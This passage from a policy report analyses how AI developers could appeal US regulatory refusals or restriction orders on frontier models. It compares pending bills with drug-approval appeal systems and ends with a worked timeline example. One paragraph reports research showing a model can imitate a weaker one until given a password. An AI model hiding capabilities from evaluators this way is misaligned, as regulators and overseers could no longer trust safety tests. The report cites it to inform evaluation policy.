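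No court would have ruled on whether the order was legal by day 18, and probably none ever would. The bill allows review of a provisional order only after a final order, so courts could not review an order that Commerce lifts early unless the developer has a constitutional claim. Commerce could therefore use a provisional order to extract concessions and then withdraw it. But it would have to tell Congress about the order within three days, and could not start again on the same facts.

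Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have either answered the developer or failed to respond by day 7. That leaves 11 days in which the D.C. Circuit could consider suspending the order. The bill sets no timetable for the court, and judges might hesitate to restart a model within days of a serious incident, but the developer could at least ask for a suspension while its model was switched off.

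### The 2024 bill that came closer to approval

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, run by an under secretary, in the Commerce Department.

Before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to run a test designed by the office for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would have sent in the results with written notice of its plans, and the under secretary could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary could have prohibited deployment.

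The bill stopped just short of requiring approval before deployment. The under secretary did not have to review every model, and the bill barred deployment only if the under secretary had prohibited it. The bill left the timing of notices to later regulations, which might have required developers to wait before deploying. Otherwise the arrangement resembled the US drug law of 1938.

A developer that received a prohibition was entitled to an explanation. It could then submit further material and request another review, which the under secretary had to finish within 90 days. It could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who, on the most natural reading, had 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

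These two routes are much like the choice between resubmission and appeal at the FDA, except that the law itself would have set the deadlines. The secretary could have replaced the under secretary's decision, so the appeal would have been a merits review by a more senior official. But a developer that went through the first review, second review and appeal in turn could have waited about nine months.

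The Senate bill had no clause on court review of a prohibition. A developer could probably still have sued under the general law on agency decisions, since the bill did not exclude it. But the bill provided no special court or fast schedule for such a case, and it had none of the FRONTIER Act's limits on stays.

### Reactions and the next Congress

Much of the early comment on the FRONTIER Act concerned its audits and its limits on state laws. The sponsors have defended it mainly in general terms. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin praised its focus on a handful of companies. The bill's most demanding audits do have that focus, but the power to issue emergency orders has no revenue threshold, so a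 small company with one very large model could face the same 10-day deadline as OpenAI.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* emphasises the protections for developers, including the hearing, the government's burden of proof and the duty to lift an order once the risk has passed. It does not mention that courts can't review most provisional orders.

The largest developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But the secretary doesn't have to issue an order, and people who fear that the government will do too little can't challenge that decision, because section 8 gives nobody a way to appeal against inaction.

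Another cosponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to commit to a date and said a vote might not come until 2027 (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill by September beyond its referral to two committees.

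Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. The Senate bill lapsed in January 2025, about two weeks after its introduction. Both House bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them in the few weeks left. If they lapse, their supporters would have to reintroduce them under new numbers and could rewrite the review clauses.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so Guthrie will no longer decide when the committee votes. Lieu is a Democrat, as are three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, which should help both bills get a hearing. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. He may find the exclusivity clause hard to accept, because it would limit his power to restrict a model.

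## How should appeal rights for AI developers be designed?

The House bills cover orders against models that developers are otherwise free to sell. A law requiring approval before release would also need rules for appealing a refusal, but the published proposals for approving frontier models say little about such appeals.

### What the proposals offer

*Certified Safe* describes the most detailed approval process. For each large project, a hypothetical federal agency would appoint a board of outside machine-learning experts and agency officials. While the developer trained its model, the developer and the board would draw up safety requirements and a plan for testing them. If the board couldn't verify that the finished model met a requirement, it could ask for more tests. It could also decide that the model would not pass in its current form, and the developer could then change the model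 or ask for a narrower release. The process has no appeal stage, so a developer that disagreed with the board would presumably have to sue.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted in 2024 that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, partly because many different parties build and use a model. Their abstract doesn't mention appeals, but having so many parties involved would complicate them. A developer could show that its model was safe by itself when the danger came from software another company had built around it.

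The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval because it expects political favouritism and undue industry influence over the regulator. Yet it thinks the informal US process is worse and calls it "essentially undisputable". Cato argues that if Congress set up a formal system, officials would have to publish their reasons and allow an appeal, but it doesn't say who should hear the appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. It doesn't discuss an appeal on the technical merits.

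In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that developers get a written explanation, a defined way to have a restriction lifted, and an appeal to another government authority. She calls these minimum rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. That overstates the rights of drug companies, since a company whose drug is refused first appeals within the FDA.

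Nobody has tried any of these ideas on a frontier model that a regulator refused to approve, so any lesson from drug regulation is an inference and has to allow for some large differences between drugs and AI systems.

### What is different about AI

A frontier model loses its commercial value quickly. *Certified Safe* said in 2024 that no lead in the industry lasted longer than a year. The FDA's median review time for a new drug was 11 months in 2022, not counting any appeal.

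Some releases also cannot be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a later ruling cannot recall those copies. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can still switch it off, as Anthropic did in June.

Independent experts are scarce. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, according to a 2020 survey that *Certified Safe* cites. Many of the others work for the companies that a regulator would oversee.

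AI tests also differ from drug trials as evidence, because their results depend partly on how hard the testers try. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. Testers can therefore prove that a model has a capability by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it doesn't prove that the model lacks it. However, a second team can often repeat an AI test in days, while repeating a drug trial takes years.

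### Who should hear the appeal

Appealing to a senior official in the agency is the cheapest option and usually the quickest. The official knows the subject and can approve the product without sending the dispute elsewhere. Outlook won its appeal this way. But the FDA's drug centre has granted few appeals, and a second appeal there has almost never overturned the first. A new AI agency would also be small, so its senior officials might have taken part in the original decision. At the very least, nobody should have to appeal to a subordinate of the person who signed the refusal, as Anthropic would have had to do at Commerce.

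A fresh technical team would be better placed to notice a mistake in the testing. It could go further than Europe's new lead assessors by rerunning the disputed tests. Finding people for it would be difficult. A conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one in the Hopveus case could exclude much of the AI field.

It would help to recruit a pool of reviewers before any dispute arose, publish their financial ties and let the developer object to particular members at the start. The regulator could then use a conflicted expert as a witness but not as a judge. None of the proposals suggests this arrangement, which is inferred from the Hopveus case.

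A tribunal offers more independence and gives both sides a reason to settle, as may have happened with lecanemab in Australia. It would need technical members, and it could be slow. Courts are independent too, but judges usually defer to regulators on scientific questions.

Experience with drug appeals suggests that a technical team that was not involved in the refusal should hear the first appeal, and a tribunal or court should hear the few disputes that remain. The team should report to the head of the agency, not to the manager who supervised the refusal. Two rounds of review by the same chain of managers would add months and probably change little.

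### Merits or legality

Reviewing only the legality of a refusal is safer than reviewing its merits if the reviewer knows less than the regulator. When a wrongful approval does much more harm than a wrongful refusal, even a fairly accurate merits reviewer can do more harm than good by approving a few dangerous products. Judges also have no good way to decide whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

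But legality review can take years and end only in an order for the regulator to decide again, as it did for Vanda. By then, probably nobody would still want the AI developer's model.

A sensible compromise, again an inference, would give the reviewer more power when a release can be reversed. The technical team or tribunal could approve a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the regulator could still withdraw it if the reviewer proved wrong. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the reviewer could identify the error and order a new decision within a fixed time, but could not authorise the release itself. This weaker appeal would be a real disadvantage for open-weight developers, and especially for researchers and small companies that depend on their models.

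### The burden of proof and free speech

Drug law requires the company to prove that its product is safe and effective. This rule is reasonable because the company designed the product and can pay for the tests. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody has a complete list of the ways such a model could cause harm. *Certified Safe* describes writing that list as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval. Without the list, a regulator could always refuse a model over a danger that the developer had never been asked to test for.

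In the US, the Constitution may also limit how much a developer has to prove. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are suspicious of rules that require people to get a licence before speaking. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that courts would protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

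If a licensing scheme does restrict speech, Mark and Scher explain, it needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The scheme doesn't need them if a court considers it content-neutral, meaning it regulates how people communicate rather than what they say. Mark and Scher think that stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon is closer to regulating conduct than speech. They concede that a court could disagree, because most safety tests judge a model by the text it produces. If it did, the government would also have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

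It could probably do so for some dangers. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the US. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons would fit that precedent, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract.

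Copying the drug rule on proof would therefore be legally risky. A safer design would divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to run the required tests and hand over the results, and the regulator would have to show which published requirement the model failed. The list of requirements in *Certified Safe* would make this easier, much as MELA's binding agreement with the FDA gave MELA something specific to enforce. If officials discovered a danger not on the list, they could use a restriction order and justify it separately. This division of the burden is an inference from the free-speech cases, not a proposal by Mark and Scher.

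They do recommend exempting an AI regulator from the usual process for making federal rules. White House review can take up to 90 days before the public sees a major proposal and another 90 before it becomes final, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Faster rulemaking makes sense, but it could mean that a developer spends months training a model under one set of rules and then fails under another. To prevent this, the law could require the regulator to judge each model by the rules in force when its developer applied, unless the regulator could show that a new danger justified a change.

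A developer that already has a licence also has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has never been approved. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable.

Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no company acquires a permanent entitlement. This would spare the government some hearings. But it could let officials remove a model from the market by declining to renew its licence, so a fair law would give refusals to renew the same appeal rights as revocations.

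### New tests and added safeguards

The FDA bars new evidence in appeals so that companies can't bypass its reviewers, whereas Australia's tribunal accepts new evidence. The case for a strict ban is weaker for AI because the evidence is easier to produce. If a developer can repeat a disputed test in three days, it makes little sense to send its application to the back of the queue. But a developer that could add evidence at any time might put less effort into its first application, leaving the appeal team to do the original review.

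*Certified Safe* suggests distinguishing between retraining a model and releasing it more narrowly. If the developer retrains the model, even slightly, testers have to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests because the change may have affected other behaviour, whereas a narrower release leaves the model unchanged.

An appeal could therefore include new analyses, repeats of tests already on file, comparisons with models on the market and proposals for a narrower release. A retrained model would need a new application, though the regulator could reuse results that retraining was unlikely to affect.

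An added filter falls between the two. It doesn't change the model, but it has to be tested before anyone can judge it. The team hearing the appeal could pause for, say, ten days while the original reviewers test the filter, then decide using the results. This would keep the specialists involved without making the developer start again. It would also have suited the June dispute over Fable 5, which ended after Anthropic trained a new filter. These rules, too, are inferences from the drug cases and the cost of AI testing.

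### Release during the appeal

A refused drug stays off the market during an appeal. The same rule for AI would protect the public and remove any reason for a developer to prolong a hopeless appeal. But the model would lose value every month, so the regulator could defeat an appeal by delaying it.

Limited release during the appeal is more promising than full release, which would make the approval rule almost pointless. In June and July the US government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before it accepted wider access. Early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws could even reduce the danger by giving defenders time to fix their software. Limited release would also produce evidence about how the safeguards worked with real users.

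However, somebody has to choose those users. De Mooy points out that about 100 organisations have early access and that the government has published no criteria for getting it. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Companies left off the list might also fall behind competitors on it.

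A law could set public criteria for early access and let an excluded organisation ask for reasons. The reviewer could allow limited release only if the developer could monitor users and revoke their access, which would rule out publishing the weights. The reviewer might also refuse limited release where a single misuse could cause a catastrophe.

When a regulator refuses a model, it should also state whether the developer's own staff may keep using it. A refused model could still be stolen from the company or do damage inside it, and *Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect. If the law covered only public release, a developer could use the refused model to build its next one while customers waited for the appeal.

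### Deadlines and silence

A 60-day review, as in Europe, would use up about a sixth of a year-long lead, which is tolerable. But several models would be superseded during a dispute as long as Outlook's.

Missing a review deadline should have a consequence for the regulator. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop officials from blocking a model through inaction, just as US drug law before 1962 stopped them from blocking a drug that way. But she was writing about a voluntary system, in which developers are mostly free to release their models anyway. If approval were required, release by default could lead an understaffed agency to let out a dangerous model by mistake. It would also encourage developers to submit more material than officials could read in time.

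If an agency's silence counts as a refusal, as it does under the AI Kill Switch Act, the public is safer and the developer can at least go to court. But the agency doesn't have to explain its refusal before the case reaches a judge.

A compromise would be to allow limited release if the reviewer missed the deadline. The developer could offer the model to vetted users on its own servers, keeping the weights private, and the case would move automatically to the tribunal or court. The agency would then have a reason to decide on time, but a missed deadline would not expose everyone to the model. Nobody has proposed this for AI, and it would work only if the list of vetted users already existed.

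The law should also specify when the time limit starts and who can pause it. De Mooy notes that neither was clear when the government delayed GPT-5.6. One short extension, with written reasons, would probably be enough for most AI appeals.

A tight deadline can still push officials into refusing a model they have not finished reviewing. De Mooy would also let them approve the model, attach conditions, limit its release, delay it for a fixed period to gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Developers should be able to appeal against any of these decisions except approval. Otherwise officials could avoid appeals by repeatedly asking for more tests, as drug reviewers can.

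### Secret evidence and trade secrets

A developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but the government may have good reasons to withhold some of it. Publishing a hacking test could show people how to attack, and disclosing an intelligence report could expose a source.

Export controls offer a partial solution. As De Mooy explains, the US has long published the technical limits that make encryption and computer hardware subject to these controls, while keeping its assessment methods secret. An AI regulator could likewise publish the capabilities that lead to a refusal without publishing the test questions. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions in the reasons given to the developer.

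Some cases will still depend on secret evidence. A judge could read it alone, but would have nobody to point out its technical flaws. British courts sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the excluded party. They generally can't discuss it with that party afterwards, which limits their usefulness. In AI cases, the advocate would also need a security-cleared technical expert. The developer could also receive a summary detailed enough to let it run a similar test itself.

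The developer also has secrets to protect. *Certified Safe* proposes giving the regulator full access to the model so that officials can repeat the developer's experiments. Reviewers with ties to a competitor should not have that access, and having the other reviewers work in a secure room on the developer's premises would be safer than sending them a copy of the weights.

It is harder for a developer to check whether the regulator treated other models the same way. Anthropic could test its rivals' public models, but it could not have checked how officials treated an unreleased one. Drug companies have the same difficulty when they complain of inconsistent treatment. A tribunal could inspect the files on both models and tell the developer only whether the regulator had applied the same standard.

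### Published reasons

The Cato Institute argues that having to give public reasons makes officials more objective. Other developers can also learn from published reasons what to fix before they apply. But a detailed refusal could reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers or frighten the developer's investors before the appeal is over. Companies raised similar objections when the FDA started publishing new refusal letters.

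The regulator could publish a short explanation immediately and the technical details after the developer has fixed the problem. If the two sides settle, they should have to publish the terms and explain which safeguards changed the result. Otherwise the next applicant could learn little from the settlement, as with the lecanemab settlement in Australia.

The reasons given for an appeal ruling may matter more in AI than in medicine. A ruling on the drug Lytenava was valuable mainly because it helped that drug. An AI developer that wins an appeal may soon replace the model, but a ruling that a certain kind of safeguard is good enough would also apply to the next one.

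De Mooy would require annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The government could easily add the number of appeals and count partial wins separately, which the FDA doesn't do in its figures.

### Appeals against an approval

When only developers can appeal, regulators can face pressure to approve systems. Letting other people contest approvals would offset that pressure. This matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release.

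The agency's own staff are the best placed to object, since they have seen the evidence. But a staff appeal may achieve little, as the FDA's handling of eteplirsen shows. The board that heard Ellis Unger's complaint could review only the procedure, and the commissioner then deferred to the official Unger was challenging. A better system would let a minimum number of reviewers, perhaps two, send a disputed approval to the same fresh team that hears developers' appeals before the AI system is released. The team would review the merits under the same deadline.

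Rival companies have a motive to delay a competitor, but they also have expertise, so their evidence can be useful. For example, researchers at Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June order. The regulator could commit to answering serious technical evidence from a rival without giving that rival the power to stop a release.

Members of the public usually lack the information to contest an approval in advance, and US courts may not let them sue. They could instead have a right to request another review when new evidence appears, such as a serious incident or a newly discovered way around the safeguards. The agency would have to reply in writing by a fixed date. A review could still lead to the withdrawal of a model that runs on the developer's servers.

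The Cato Institute, the Center for American Progress and De Mooy all focus on protecting developers and the public from unjustified restrictions, and none proposes a way to appeal an approval.

### One refusal under three designs

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public through its own servers. In the regulator's tests, with the safeguards switched off, the model breaks into a simulated company network without help. The developer says its safeguards block requests for such attacks. The reviewers refuse to approve the model because they think users will get round any safeguard. The developer spends 20 days preparing an appeal and builds a stronger filter in that time.

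To make the comparison fair, we assume that whoever hears the appeal eventually agrees with the developer that the old safeguards are good enough for vetted security companies and the new filter is good enough for the public.

The timings come from drug regulation where possible. The FDA-like design uses the 30-day goal, which runs from a meeting held 30 days after the developer appeals, and the two-month goal for a minor resubmission. The European-like design uses the 60-day re-examination. The tribunal takes 169 days, the length of Eisai's case in Australia. The other timings are assumptions: 30 days for the FDA-like reviewers to reconsider, 20 for a European-like authority to confirm an opinion, 60 for that authority to handle a new application, and 15 for the tribunal to rule on limited release.

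| Design | Days since refusal | Who decides | Decision | Who can use the model |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| FDA-like | 50 | Original reviewers | They decline to reconsider | Nobody |
| | 110 | Senior official | Safeguards can be enough, but the new filter needs a resubmission | Nobody |
| | 170 | Original reviewers | They approve the model with the new filter | The public |
| European-like | 80 | Same committee, new lead assessors | It supports a narrower release | Nobody |
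| | 100 | Central authority | It confirms the narrower release | Vetted companies |
| | 160 | Committee and authority | They approve a new application with the filter | The public |
| Tribunal | 35 | Tribunal | It allows limited release during the appeal | Vetted companies |
| | 189 | Tribunal | It approves the model with the new filter | The public |

The public gets the model at roughly the same time under all three designs, between day 160 and day 189. The date when the first users get it varies more, from day 35 to day 170. The tribunal lets them start earliest only because it can allow limited release, a power that legislators could also give to an FDA-like official. If the tribunal had to finish within 60 days, as a European committee does, the public would have the model by day 80.

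The reviewers distrust all safeguards, so the developer needs someone to overrule them on that point before it resubmits with its new filter. Skipping the appeal and resubmitting on day 20 would work if the reviewers had objected only to the old filter.

The result would change if the developer wanted to publish the weights, because users could remove the filter and nobody could withdraw the model later. The appeal would then depend on what the model could do without safeguards. Given the facts here, the refusal would probably stand under all three designs.
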